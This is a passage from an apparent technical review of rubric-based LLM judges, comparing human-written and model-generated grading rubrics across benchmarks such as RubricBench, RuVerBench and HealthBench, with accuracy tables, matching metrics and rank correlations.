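| Average | 57.4 | 57.3 | −0.1 |

They also tested GPT-5.4, which scored 61.1% without a rubric and 60.3% with its own.

GPT-4o-mini appears in both experiments, and its own rubrics helped in one and hurt in the other. Most of the disagreement comes from the condition without a rubric, where the two groups' scores differ by 16 points. The difference may be due to how much the judge reasoned before answering. Zhou and colleagues describe this condition as a direct verdict with no written reasoning, yet the prompt they print tells the judge to compare the responses and explain itself first. If the judges did answer without reasoning, the effect would be worst for models that don't reason unless asked. GPT-4o-mini and the chat version of DeepSeek-v3.2,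 which are both models of this kind, had the two lowest scores. This explanation is a guess, but rerunning those two judges with and without reasoning would show whether it is right.

Comparing no rubric with a self-written one isolates the effect of the criteria less well than comparing two rubrics does. Adding a rubric also changes the procedure, because the judge must check both responses point by point before deciding. An improvement could come mostly from the checking rather than the criteria. The rubric gap doesn't have this problem, because the judge follows the same steps with both rubrics.

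Self-written rubrics clearly reduce accuracy on ordinary pairs. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell by 8.5 points on the three general benchmarks, with losses in ten of their twelve categories. Some of the largest losses were in conversation, where accuracy on RewardBench's chat pairs dropped from 96.1% to 80.7%. Accuracy on RM-Bench's middle difficulty level dropped from 91.1% to 72.5%.

The two categories that improved, both in RewardBench 2, were precise instruction following, which rose from 67.5% to 70.2%, and safety, which rose from 83.3% to 84.4%. The gain in instruction following fits the domain results on RubricBench, where models came closest to human rubrics when the prompt stated the requirements explicitly. A developer adding self-written rubrics to a judge would do well to try them on such prompts first and to check that they don't make the judge worse on other kinds of prompts.

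### What changes along with the rubric

The experiment swaps whole rubrics, so it changes their length and ordering as well as their criteria. The human-written rubrics are short, plain lists, while the OpenRubrics ones are about three times as long and sorted by importance. A longer list gives the judge more chances to make a mistake and more minor points to be distracted by.

However, the length of the rubrics doesn't seem to explain much of the gap. Sun and colleagues' prompt asks for four to seven criteria and tells the model not to reward length or polish unless the user asked for them. In their test, GPT-OSS-120B scored 59.0% with its own rubrics, compared with 56.4% with the longer ones in the original experiment. It still scored 24.1 points higher with human-written rubrics.

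How the rubrics are generated also matters little. Gemini-3-Flash scored 58.1% with rubrics generated by OpenRubrics, 56.8% with Auto-Rubric and 56.6% with RocketEval. How the rubrics are applied matters more. Given the same human-written rubrics, Gemini-3-Flash scored 85.3% with the OpenRubrics procedure, 83.0% with that of TICK and 80.6% with that of CheckEval, a similar checklist method. The exact size of the gap therefore depends on the procedure, but nothing in these results suggests that another procedure would eliminate it.

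The design doesn't show why the judge fails with its own rubrics. A generated rubric might lack the decisive criterion, or include it in a form the judge can't apply reliably. Either problem would lower accuracy in the same way. Zhou and colleagues also had people apply the two kinds of rubric, which helps distinguish these explanations.

Human-written rubrics have been called an upper bound for judging with rubrics, but other criteria can succeed where the human ones fail. In Sun and colleagues' test, GPT-OSS-120B misjudged 194 pairs with the human-written rubrics. With criteria learned from preference data, it got 152 of those 194 right, or 78%, when guessing would have gotten about half. In one of these cases, a prompt for a piece of light fiction, the verdict under the human-written rubric depended on whether the response named a specific breakfast item. With the learned criteria, the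 judge chose the more coherent story, which people had also preferred.

A rubric can also have high preference accuracy without resembling what an expert would write. Liu and Wang trained a small model to write rubrics and rewarded it whenever a fixed judge, using its rubric, scored the preferred response above the other. With training, the model's rubrics helped the judge pick the preferred response more often, but they agreed less with expert rubrics.

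## Separating the writing of a rubric from its use

To find out how much of a judge's error comes from its rubric and how much from applying it badly, Zhou and colleagues drew 100 pairs at random from RubricBench and recruited two annotators with experience in evaluating language models. Working independently, the annotators chose the better response under two conditions, with the human-written rubric and with one that Gemini had generated. Gemini did the same. The table gives preference accuracy in percent:

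| Who applied the rubric | Human-written rubric | Gemini's rubric | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 61 | 31 |
| Gemini | 83 | 54 | 29 |
| Difference | 9 | 7 | |

### What each factor contributes

Accuracy rises by 38 points from the worst combination to the best. Changing the rubric first adds 29 points, and then changing who applies it adds 9. In the opposite order, changing who applies the rubric adds 7 points, and then changing the rubric adds 31. Averaged over the two orders, the rubric accounts for 30 points (79% of the total) and whoever applies it for 8 (21%).

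Most of the problem with Gemini's rubrics must be the criteria they contain. The annotators scored only 7 points higher with these rubrics than Gemini did, whereas they should have done well if the rubrics had mostly contained the decisive criteria in a form that models can't apply.

With 100 pairs, each accuracy has a 95% sampling error of 5 to 10 points. Assuming the four results are independent, each average contribution has an error of about 8 points. The rubric then contributes between 22 and 38 points, and the person or model applying it contributes between almost 0 and 16. The rubric clearly has the larger effect, but the size of the effect from who applies it is very uncertain.

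Those margins account for the choice of pairs but not the choice of annotators, and two annotators are too few to represent people in general. Zhou and colleagues don't say how they combined the two sets of answers, which Gemini model they used, or in what order the annotators saw the rubrics. If the annotators judged each pair twice and saw the human-written rubric first, they would already have known what to look for the second time, which would make the 61% too high.

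The study also has no condition in which people judge without a rubric. *SoK* (2026), a review of legal grading, lists a judge without a rubric among the baselines that any study of generated rubrics needs. In this study, that baseline would show whether Gemini's rubrics misled the annotators or merely failed to help them. If the annotators would have scored 80% without a rubric, Gemini's rubrics lowered their score.

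### How judges misapply a correct rubric

Even with human-written rubrics, Gemini got 17 of the 100 pairs wrong. Zhou and colleagues sort such errors into four types and give one example of each, but they don't say how common each type is.

The judge may treat a rubric's requirement as optional. In one example, a user wants to space out planets in a 3D program, and the rubric requires a complete replacement for the function that generates them. Response A supplies the whole function, while response B supplies a partial patch and a separate alternative. The judge notes that B isn't complete but picks it for its better explanation.

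The judge may also give criteria the wrong weight by counting them. In a prompt about a quarterback's interceptions, the rubric requires a real NFL quarterback and a screenplay format. Response A is a screenplay about an invented player. Response B names a real quarterback but puts him in college football, and it isn't a screenplay. The judge picks A because it meets four of the five criteria. The example is debatable because most rubric scoring counts passes and B seems to break both requirements, so a person who followed the rubric strictly might well choose A too.

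Both responses to the hydration question mentioned earlier meet every criterion, and the judge breaks the tie with a reason that isn't in the rubric. It calls response B "marginally superior" for recommending healthier hydration practices.

The last type is failing to reject an inadequate answer to an infeasible request. For the SQL-to-MongoDB task, the rubric implies that a response should offer a working converter with a limited scope. Response A attempts the conversion, but its code doesn't compile. Response B compiles but has only comments where the conversion code should be. The judge decides that compiling matters most and picks B.

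The setup is partly to blame. The judging prompt accepts only A or B as a verdict, so the judge could not have rejected both converters or declared the hydration answers equal. The criteria in the human-written rubrics are also unranked. Zhou and colleagues suggest that weights, or a distinction between hard and soft requirements, might help.

In the first three cases, the judge checked each criterion correctly but made mistakes when turning the results into a verdict. Testing each check on its own would miss these mistakes, but it can measure how often the judge gets a check wrong.

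### RubricEval: single checks in instruction following

*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,486 test cases built from existing instruction-following benchmarks. Each has an instruction, a response from an open-weight model, and one criterion that a person wrote or verified. The judge decides whether the response meets the criterion. Its score is balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet criteria, so guessing gives 50%.

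The labels came from models. Four of them first checked each response against the full list of criteria, and the researchers discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The four then rechecked the disputed criteria, and the 2,034 on which they now agreed became the easy set. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the arguments about the remaining criteria, and the 1,452 on which those two agreed became the hard set.

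The best score on the easy set was 89.9%, from Qwen3-235B. On the hard set, o3 came first with 84.8%, but it had helped set the labels. Gemini-3-Pro, which had not, scored 83.0%, while GPT-5.1 scored 72.3% and GPT-4o 56.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 55.7%, partly because the hard set was made up of cases on which it and three other models had disagreed, so in every case at least one of the four had been wrong.

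When people relabeled 160 cases from both sets, they agreed with the models' labels 85% of the time. A judge that always matched people would therefore score only about 85%, and Gemini-3-Pro's score may be close to the highest these labels allow.

### RuVerBench: single checks on long outputs

RuVerBench, from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), has human labels and much longer material. Of its 2,458 cases, 1,615 come from deep research, where a system searches for information and writes a report, and 843 come from agentic coding, where a model uses tools to work on a software project. The reports average 7,100 tokens and the coding transcripts 49,400. The criteria come from existing collections, including ResearchRubrics.

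Two groups of annotators labeled every case independently and agreed on 90.4% of them. The researchers then resolved each disagreement by going back to the evidence. The whole process took about 500 hours. The researchers had already removed criteria that were subjective or impossible to verify, so the test is somewhat easier than everyday use.

Balanced accuracy, in percent, was:

| Judge | Deep research | Agentic coding |
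|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9 | 77.1 |
| Human annotators (average) | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best models are about as reliable as the annotators, who had an advantage because their own answers helped set the labels. One of the two annotator groups scored 86.2% on coding, below GPT-5.4. Weaker judges score much lower on the long coding transcripts.

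Peng and colleagues found two main kinds of error. A judge sometimes accepts partial evidence as full compliance and sometimes adds a requirement. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described a filter for copied code because the answer never explicitly called the filter a necessary precaution.

### What makes checking more reliable

Checking one criterion per call usually helps. In Pan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% this way and 70.4% when it checked the whole list at once. That comparison is biased because GPT-4.1 was one of the labeling models, and the test cases were ones on which the labeling models had disagreed when given whole lists. Qwen2.5-32B, which did no labeling, still improved from 69.9% to 77.4%. Writing out the reasoning before each verdict raised Qwen's score by a further 8.4 points and GPT-4.1's by 6.7.

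Checking each criterion in a separate call matters most for long material. On a fifth of RuVerBench, Peng and colleagues found that putting five coding criteria in one call lowered some judges' scores by more than 30 points, while batching made much less difference on deep research tasks. RubricBench's judge checks every criterion for both responses in one call. Those responses are far shorter than coding transcripts, but separate calls might still prevent some of the judge's errors.

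Repeating a check and taking the majority verdict helps only if the judge is usually right. If it is right with probability p, the majority of three independent votes is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Taking the majority of three independent votes raises 80% accuracy to about 90% but lowers 30% to about 22%. In Peng and colleagues' tests, three to five votes gave most of the benefit, which reached about 4 points in coding. GPT-OSS-120B did worse with nine votes than with one, because it was wrong more often than right on about a fifth of the coding criteria.

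Combining different judges has similar limits. Peng and colleagues report that the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16.1% in deep research, but this is more than chance would produce. If each model erred independently on 8% of cases, any two would share about 4% of their combined errors, so some criteria seem to be hard for all of them. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found more overlap with JEV, which returns probabilities without written reasoning. On JEV's most confident errors, language-model judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors were independent. Passing JEV's uncertain verdicts to one of these judges improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 points.

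Clearer wording doesn't reliably help either. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a way of clarifying rubrics without human labels and reports that judges then agreed more with one another, but not more with people.

### How much of the error comes from the rubric

Even fairly accurate checks can produce many wrong verdicts. Suppose a rubric has five criteria, and the better response meets all five while the other meets four. A judge checks both responses against each criterion, picks the one with the higher count, and chooses at random if they tie. If each check has an independent 90% chance of being right, the judge will pick the better response only 79% of the time. At 95% accuracy per check, that rises to 88%. With human-written rubrics, most of RubricBench's judges score between 79% and 88%, so ordinary checking errors could explain much of what they still get wrong.

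Other evidence suggests that the rubric matters more than its application. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, scores for the same code varied about four times as much between separately generated rubrics as between repeated judgments with one rubric. However, this comparison measures consistency, and a judge can be consistently wrong. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that a judge's capability mattered little with a full rubric but did matter without one. That result is based on agreement among models, not with people. On RubricBench, capability still matters, since GPT-4o-mini makes far more errors than stronger judges using the same human-written rubrics.

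In the 100-pair study, Gemini made 46 errors with its own rubrics. Giving it human-written rubrics removed 29 of those errors, or 63%. Having people apply Gemini's rubrics removed only 7, or 15%. On the full benchmark, human-written rubrics removed between 56% and 65% of the errors for six of the seven judges, and half for GPT-4o-mini.

Poor rubric writing therefore accounts for roughly half to two thirds of the errors on these hard pairs. In the 100-pair study, 8 errors remained even when people applied human-written rubrics. Zhou and colleagues attribute model judges' remaining errors partly to ambiguity in what people prefer. Gaps in the human-written rubrics or wrong labels may account for others.

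## Matching generated criteria against human ones

Most errors that judges make with their own rubrics come from the criteria, so it makes sense to compare those criteria directly with human ones. Zhou and colleagues counted how many criteria each generated rubric shared with the human-written rubric for the same prompt. This comparison requires no judge or responses, but the results depend heavily on the rule for deciding when two differently worded criteria count as the same.

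### Recall, unmatched rate and F1

Rubric recall is the share of human-written criteria that at least one generated criterion matches. If the human-written rubric has M criteria and H of them have a match, then

recall = H / M

The unmatched rate, which RubricBench calls the hallucination rate, is the share of generated criteria that match no human-written one. If U of the K generated criteria have no match, then

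unmatched rate = U / K

Structural F1 combines the two measures. It treats 1 minus the unmatched rate as precision and takes the harmonic mean with recall:

F1 = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low whenever either one is low. A generator therefore can't get a good F1 by listing fifty criteria or by listing a single safe one.

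The human-written rubric for the walking tour had four criteria: three sights, two hours, rest breaks and an accessible route. Suppose a model writes these six:

- Does the plan include three sights?
- Does the plan fit into two hours?
- Is the tour suitable for elderly visitors?
- Does the plan give the history of each sight?
- Does the plan list opening hours?
- Is the tone friendly?

The first two generated criteria have a match. The third is on the right subject but leaves out what makes a tour suitable, so a strict matcher rejects it. Recall is 2/4, or 50%, the unmatched rate is 4/6, or 67%, and F1 is 0.40. With the same two rubrics, a lenient matcher might match the third criterion to both rest breaks and accessibility. Recall would then be 100%, the unmatched rate 50% and F1 0.67.

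Repetition also distorts the unmatched rate. If the model added "Does the tour take no more than 120 minutes?", recall would stay at 50% but the unmatched rate would fall from 67% to 57%.

### The matching rule

Zhou and colleagues split the generated and human-written rubrics into lists with one item per line. They then use a language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to check whether each generated item is equivalent to any human-written one. To match, two items must check the same constraint, so an item about general quality doesn't match one about Markdown structure. The generated item also must not be much broader or vaguer than the human-written one. Matching items should accept and reject essentially the same responses.

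People who labeled 200 of the generated items agreed with the matcher 79% of the time. Qwen3-14B, a smaller model from the same family, agreed with it 85% of the time on the full set. Much of the 79% agreement could be chance, because most generated items have no match. Two raters who each marked 70% of items as unmatched at random would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so 79% is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. This is a rough estimate, since the 200 items came from a stratified sample whose makeup the preprint doesn't report. The preprint also doesn't report whether the matcher more often missed real matches or found false ones. If it mostly missed real matches, the true unmatched rates are lower than the published ones.

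Splitting by line may cause another error by counting headings as criteria. The OpenRubrics prompt asks for criteria under four headings, and any heading left in the list would count as unmatched. If all four were included in the average of 15.4 items, they would raise the unmatched rate from about 63% to the reported 72.6%. Zhou and colleagues don't say whether they removed the headings.

### Results for five generators

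| Method | Recall | Unmatched rate | F1 | Criteria per rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheckEval | 53.8% | 68.7% | 38.2 | 14.6 |
| OpenRubrics | 47.5% | 72.6% | 31.5 | 15.4 |
| Auto-Rubric | 40.4% | 76.2% | 28.3 | 13.2 |
| RocketEval | 35.4% | 54.1% | 38.3 | 4.4 |
| TICK | 26.3% | 74.1% | 24.8 | 6.3 |

The F1 scores are a little lower than the formula gives for these recalls and unmatched rates, probably because Zhou and colleagues calculated F1 for each prompt and then averaged the scores.

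The three methods that write long lists have the highest recall but still miss around half of the criteria the annotators wrote. RocketEval writes about as many criteria as a person would and has the lowest unmatched rate, but it misses nearly two thirds of the human-written criteria. CheckEval's lead is partly due to human input because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, it starts from high-level criteria that people had selected.

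The long lists also seem repetitive. About four of the 15 criteria in an average OpenRubrics rubric match a human one, but at a recall of 47.5%, those four cover only two or three of the criteria in a human-written rubric of five. The prompt encourages repetition by asking for a list of pitfalls, described as the inverse of the essential criteria.

Low recall can't fully explain why judges do badly with generated rubrics. Gemini-3-Flash was far more accurate with two randomly picked human-written criteria, which make up about 40% of a typical human rubric, than with complete OpenRubrics rubrics, whose average recall is higher. Perhaps models recover the obvious criteria, which both responses meet, and miss the ones that distinguish the better response. Generated criteria that match no human one may also lead the judge to the wrong response, as happens in two of the examples Zhou and colleagues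 print.

### Rubrics that accept a false premise

One of these is the savings question that gives no interest rate. The generated rubric checks whether the arithmetic is correct under the response's assumptions. The response that asks for the rate fails because it contains no number, while the one that makes up a rate of 3% passes.

Recall is zero here, but the two rubrics also conflict, which recall does not measure. One human-written criterion is that the response should not calculate a figure from guessed values, and the generated rubric in effect requires such a figure, so no response can satisfy both.

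The other example is the request to convert SQL to MongoDB in "all the cases". The annotators wanted a response to call this unrealistic. The generated rubric requires complete coverage, the JSqlParser library and the Visitor design pattern. The library and the pattern are unnecessary, but an honest response could use both. Requiring complete coverage is worse because it rewards a false claim. All three criteria count equally toward the unmatched rate, which would be more informative if it separated criteria that contradict the human rubric from those that only add to it.

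In both examples, the model treated the prompt as feasible and wrote checks for carrying it out, while the annotators considered whether anyone could carry it out. Zhou and colleagues don't report how often this happens. The SQL example is also debatable, since a programmer might take "all the cases" to mean all the common kinds of query.

### Rigidity and necessity

Zhou and colleagues also compared the two kinds of criteria without matching them. Claude Haiku 4.5 read each criterion with its prompt and scored it from 1 to 5 for necessity and for rigidity. A necessity score of 5 means that the user asked for the requirement or that every correct answer must meet it, and a 1 means that the criterion's writer invented it. A rigidity score of 5 means that the criterion allows no variation, as with an exact word count, and a 1 means that it is too vague to enforce.

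| | Human-written (574) | Generated (732) |
|---|---|---|
| Average necessity | 3.83 | 3.68 |
| Necessity of 1 | 10.1% | 17.9% |
| Average rigidity | 3.26 | 3.39 |
| Rigidity of 5 | 7.7% | 12.8% |
| High rigidity, low necessity | 8.4% | 13.7% |

The correlation between rigidity and necessity was 0.31 for human-written criteria and 0.13 for generated ones, so the human-written criteria were somewhat more likely than the generated ones to be strict about what was necessary.

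These differences are modest, and they suggest that "hallucination rate" is a poor name for the share of generated criteria that match no human one. If the 732 criteria are typical, 17.9% of generated criteria would receive the lowest necessity score, while 54% to 76% are unmatched. At most a third of the unmatched criteria could then have received that score.

The scores come from a single model, and Zhou and colleagues do not report checking them against human ratings. A model that leaves the interest rate out of its own rubric might also rate a criterion about it as unnecessary. This could be one reason a tenth of the human-written criteria got the lowest score, even though a senior reviewer had already removed inessential ones.

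### Showing the model similar rubrics

A model might write more human-like rubrics if given human-written examples. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) tested this on HealthBench and ResearchRubrics. Qwen3-14B wrote rubrics with no examples, with human-written rubrics for randomly chosen prompts, and with human-written rubrics for similar prompts. The two conditions with examples used 20 at a time on HealthBench and 5 on ResearchRubrics.

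Their matching gives partial credit. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, rates the similarity of every human-written criterion to every generated one from 0 to 9, and each criterion keeps its best score. Averaging these scores over the human-written criteria gives recall, and averaging them over the generated ones gives precision. The resulting F1 scores, on a scale up to 1, were:

| Examples shown | HealthBench (300 prompts) | HealthBench (hard) | ResearchRubrics |
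|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.521 | 0.474 | 0.514 |
| Random prompts | 0.548 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Similar prompts | 0.558 | 0.514 | 0.523 |
| Similar prompts, reasoning off | 0.567 | 0.523 | 0.576 |

On the 300 HealthBench prompts, more than half of the improvement came from showing the model any examples. Choosing examples from similar prompts added 0.010, and turning off the model's reasoning added 0.009. On ResearchRubrics, random examples made the score slightly worse, and turning off reasoning had the largest effect. Dhole and Agichtein don't report a run with reasoning off and no examples, so it's hard to know how much of the best result comes from using rubrics from similar prompts.

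One HealthBench user is in labor at a rural health post that has no surgical unit. The physicians' 14 criteria include raising the hips if the umbilical cord comes out first and massaging the uterus to control bleeding after the birth. Without examples, the model wrote ten mostly general criteria, such as recommending a transfer and listing warning signs. When given similar rubrics as examples, it added monitoring the patient and preparing for transport but still left out the criteria about the cord and the massage.

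The rubric written without examples also gives all five of its negative criteria the wrong sign, a mistake that matching on meaning can't detect. In HealthBench, a response receives the points for every criterion it satisfies, so the −5 points the model gave to "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care" penalize a response for being careful. When Dhole and Agichtein scored physicians' answers to the 300 prompts, the average was −0.035 under rubrics written without examples and 0.366 under the physicians' rubrics. Reversed signs would explain at least some of that difference.

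Similar rubrics reduced omissions but increased repetition. Two criteria counted as a match if their similarity was at least 0.2 out of 1. By that measure, the share of human-written criteria that the model missed fell from 56.4% to 41.2%, and the unmatched rate fell from 55.7% to 41.6%. The share of pairs of generated criteria that were near-duplicates rose from 12.6% to 17.0%.

Dhole and Agichtein also trained the model to write rubrics, and their results suggest that a rubric can become more similar to a human-written one while grading less like it. In one version, they used reinforcement learning that rewarded the model mainly for similarity to human-written rubrics. Its F1 on the 300 prompts rose from 0.521 to 0.551, but the rank correlation between its rubrics' scores for physicians' answers and those from the human-written rubrics fell from 0.43 to 0.33. Fine-tuning directly on human-written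 rubrics lowered F1 to 0.481 but raised the correlation to 0.46.

### Criteria for a whole task

Models come much closer to people when they write one set of criteria for a whole task rather than for each prompt. Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026), in *Learning to Judge*, had five models write criteria for four datasets whose developers had already defined their own. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, usually wrote between five and eight criteria. Averaged over the five models, the share of distinct generated criteria that corresponded to a human one was:

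| Dataset | Task | No examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| USR | Conversation | 91% | 82% |
| HelpSteer2 | Following instructions | 87% | 88% |
| SumPubMed | Biomedical summaries | 73% | 62% |
| SummEval | News summaries | 61% | 49% |

The unmatched rate is therefore between 9% and 51%, lower than for any of the RubricBench generators. The task is easier because broad qualities such as coherence and relevance suit almost any text, so a model will almost certainly generate them. Each set also has so few criteria that a single mismatch changes a model's score a lot. The examples here came from the task itself, not from human rubrics, which may be why they didn't help as they did on HealthBench.

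The models' criteria overlapped less than the table might suggest. For conversation, GPT-4o listed seven criteria: coherence, relevance, engagement, creativity, depth, humor and politeness. Llama's list shares the first three by name and adds fluency and contextual understanding. For biomedical summaries, the two lists share accuracy, clarity and relevance, again three of seven, or four if GPT-4o's "coverage" means the same as Llama's "completeness".

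Models applying the same criterion didn't always give similar scores. Siro and colleagues had several models apply the same rubric and measured their agreement with the intraclass correlation, where 1 means identical scores and 0 means no consistent agreement. For conversations, agreement ranged from 0.73 to 0.81 on Llama's criteria and from 0.40 to 0.78 on GPT-4o's. For biomedical summaries, it was below 0.2 on every criterion, including accuracy, which both Llama and GPT-4o had listed and which a matcher would count as a perfect match.

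### Unmatched criteria can be valid

An unmatched criterion may still be a good one that the annotators left out of the finished rubric. This is likely in RubricBench, because the senior reviewer kept only criteria that both annotators agreed on. If only one annotator thought of a sensible requirement, a model that listed it would raise its unmatched rate.

Differences in level of detail cause a similar problem. Suppose the human-written criterion is "Is the route accessible to people who walk with difficulty?" and the model writes "Does the route avoid stairs?" and "Does the route avoid steep hills?" Neither accepts exactly the same responses as the original, so a strict matcher counts one omission and two unmatched criteria, even though together the two cover most of what the annotator wanted. Some researchers have avoided this by asking a model whether the generated rubric as a whole covers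 each expert criterion.

*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) suggests that many unhelpful criteria are still reasonable. Reviewers manually checked generated checklist items, including 102 that the researchers had classed as reducing agreement with human evaluations. They found more than 85% of these 102 items consistent and usable, while about 10% failed to address the response properly. A sound criterion can still make a judge less accurate, for example by drawing attention to a minor point on which the worse response does better.

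Another approach tests criteria against the purpose of the task, without a human-written rubric. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026), five simulated experts propose objectives for the prompt and rate how relevant each criterion is to each objective, from 0 to 3. The method also mixes in decoys, such as generic statements about quality and criteria from a neighboring subject, and checks that the real criteria score higher. This would credit a good criterion that the annotators had missed. But it might not have caught the flaw in the savings rubric. If none of the simulated experts noticed the missing interest rate, correct arithmetic would look like a highly relevant objective.

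### The definition of a match

Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, measured how much the scores depend on the matching rule. They used 105 HealthBench prompts and rubrics from three generators, Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Opus 5. With Dhole and Agichtein's 0-to-9 ratings, F1 was around 0.5. They then kept the rubrics the same and gave the matching model three other definitions:

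- Two criteria match if knowing whether a response meets one is a good guide to whether it meets the other.
- A generated criterion matches an expert one if editing a response to meet the first would make it meet the second.
- A generated criterion matches an expert one if every response that meets the first must also meet the second.

F1 fell as low as 0.1 under the last definition. The criteria "recommends calling an ambulance" and "tells the user to seek emergency care" would probably match under any of the definitions. "Lists warning signs" and "mentions heavy bleeding as a warning sign" might match under the first but not the last, since a response can list warning signs without mentioning bleeding.

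The cutoff on a similarity scale matters just as much. Skalnes and colleagues report how many generated criteria reach each score on the 0-to-9 scale, separately for criteria that a sample response met and those it didn't. Converted to unmatched rates, with the range covering both groups, their figures are:

| Lowest score that counts as a match | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Claude Opus 5 |
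|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25–46% | 19–31% | 31–41% |
| 5 | 54–72% | 47–66% | 59–70% |
| 7 | 74–86% | 71–84% | 78–87% |
| 9 | 96–99% | 95–99% | 97–98% |

Depending on the cutoff, a researcher could use these data to report that Opus 5 invents about a third of its criteria or nearly all of them. Dhole and Agichtein's results are also sensitive to the cutoff. For rubrics written without examples, raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 increased the unmatched rate from 8.7% to 55.7%.

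As written, RubricBench's rule is even stricter than the last of the three definitions, because two criteria match only if they accept and reject the same responses. Yet its F1 scores range from 25 to 38 out of 100, well above the equivalent of 10 under that definition. Differences in prompts and generators could explain this, but the matcher may also apply the rule more leniently than its instructions say.

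Comparisons between generators are more reliable than the absolute figures when they use the same matcher and prompts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has the lowest unmatched rates at cutoffs of 3, 5 and 7, but the average F1 scores of the three models differ by at most 0.04. These scores are also close to what Dhole and Agichtein found for the much older Qwen3-14B, though they used a different matching model. Either rubric writing has improved little since Qwen3-14B, or this measure is bad at detecting improvement.

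### How well two people agree

How good a recall of 47.5% is depends on how many criteria two people would share if they wrote rubrics for the same prompt. If they shared only half, 47.5% would be respectable.

The most direct evidence comes from medical notes. In *Consultation Checklists*, Savkov, Moramarco and colleagues (2022) asked two clinicians to list every fact discussed in the same ten mock consultations. The second clinician, who tended to include more detail, listed 93.7% of the first's items, while the first listed 78.3% of the second's. With either list as the reference, the F1 is about 0.85, far higher than for any of the generated rubrics. The results were almost the same for medically critical items alone.

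That is probably close to the most agreement one could expect. The clinicians were recording what they had heard and didn't have to decide what a good answer would need. Their lists were also long, at 56 items for a ten-minute consultation, and a match required only the same information. Even so, more than a fifth of one clinician's items were missing from the other's list. Two people working from only a prompt would presumably agree less.

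In the clinical study by Shah and colleagues, two clinicians independently wrote a rubric for each of 823 cases, which is closer to the task in RubricBench. The researchers compared the rubrics by how they ranked sample notes, not by which criteria they shared. The rankings agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.38 to 0.43 in the later experiments. Overlap in criteria would have been hard to interpret, because every rubric had to include two standard criteria and clinicians could start from a prefilled draft.

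The same study shows that a human-written rubric can disagree with its author's own judgment. Each clinician picked the best and worst of several notes, and their rubric passed only if it scored the best note above the worst in all three runs. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed. The scoring model may have caused some of the failures, but an expert's first draft is clearly not always a reliable standard.

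RubricBench lacks a figure for how much of one person's rubric another person recovers. Zhou and colleagues could get it by running the matcher on the two annotators' drafts for each prompt, which the reviewer later merged. If the figure were 90%, OpenRubrics would be recovering about half as much as a second annotator. If it were 55%, OpenRubrics would be recovering nearly as much, and its low accuracy would have to come mainly from the criteria it adds or from which ones it misses.

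## Comparing rankings, and asking experts which rubric is better

Two rubrics can share few criteria and still rank responses in the same order. Suppose walking-tour plans that include rest breaks also tend to follow level routes. A rubric that checks only for breaks would then rank the plans much the same as one that checks only for level routes, even though matching the rubrics' text would show no overlap. Several groups have therefore scored the same responses with a generated rubric and an expert one and compared the rankings. Two groups have also shown experts both kinds of rubric and asked which is better.

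### Rank correlation

Suppose a human-written rubric and two generated ones score four walking-tour plans as follows:

| Plan | Human-written rubric | Generated, six criteria | Generated, three criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and about 0 on average when they are unrelated. If there are no ties,

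ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of responses and d is the difference between a response's two ranks. The six-criterion rubric swaps B and C, so d is 1 for each of them and 0 for the others. That gives ρ = 1 − (6 × 2) / (4 × 15) = 0.8.

The three-criterion rubric gives A, B and C the same score. Tied responses each get the average of the places they occupy, here 2, so ρ is 0.77. The correlation is almost as high as before, though this rubric is much less useful for choosing a plan.

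Two other measures penalize ties more heavily. Pairwise accuracy is the share of response pairs that the generated rubric orders as the expert rubric does. The six-criterion rubric gets five of the six pairs right (83%), while the three-criterion one gets only the three pairs that include D (50%). Top-1 consistency holds if every response that the generated rubric ranks first is also first under the expert rubric. The six-criterion rubric passes, and the three-criterion one fails because B and C tie with A for first place.

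### Results on 700 prompts

In *GenRubric*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared how expert and generated rubrics ranked responses to 700 prompts: 300 from HealthBench, 300 from PRBench (half finance, half law) and 100 from ResearchRubrics. The prompts already had expert rubrics, and the generators wrote theirs from the prompt alone. Each prompt had eight responses, from models ranging from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2. One judge, Qwen3.5-27B, checked the responses against the criteria in both rubrics.

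| Rubric writer | ρ | Pairwise accuracy | Top-1 consistency | Rubric length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenRubric-14B | 0.46 | 61% | 36% | 1,266 |
| GenRubric-8B | 0.45 | 61% | 38% | 1,253 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 58% | 22% | 647 |
| GenRubric-4B | 0.43 | 59% | 32% | 1,199 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.41 | 54% | 14% | 511 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.28 | 42% | 6% | 299 |
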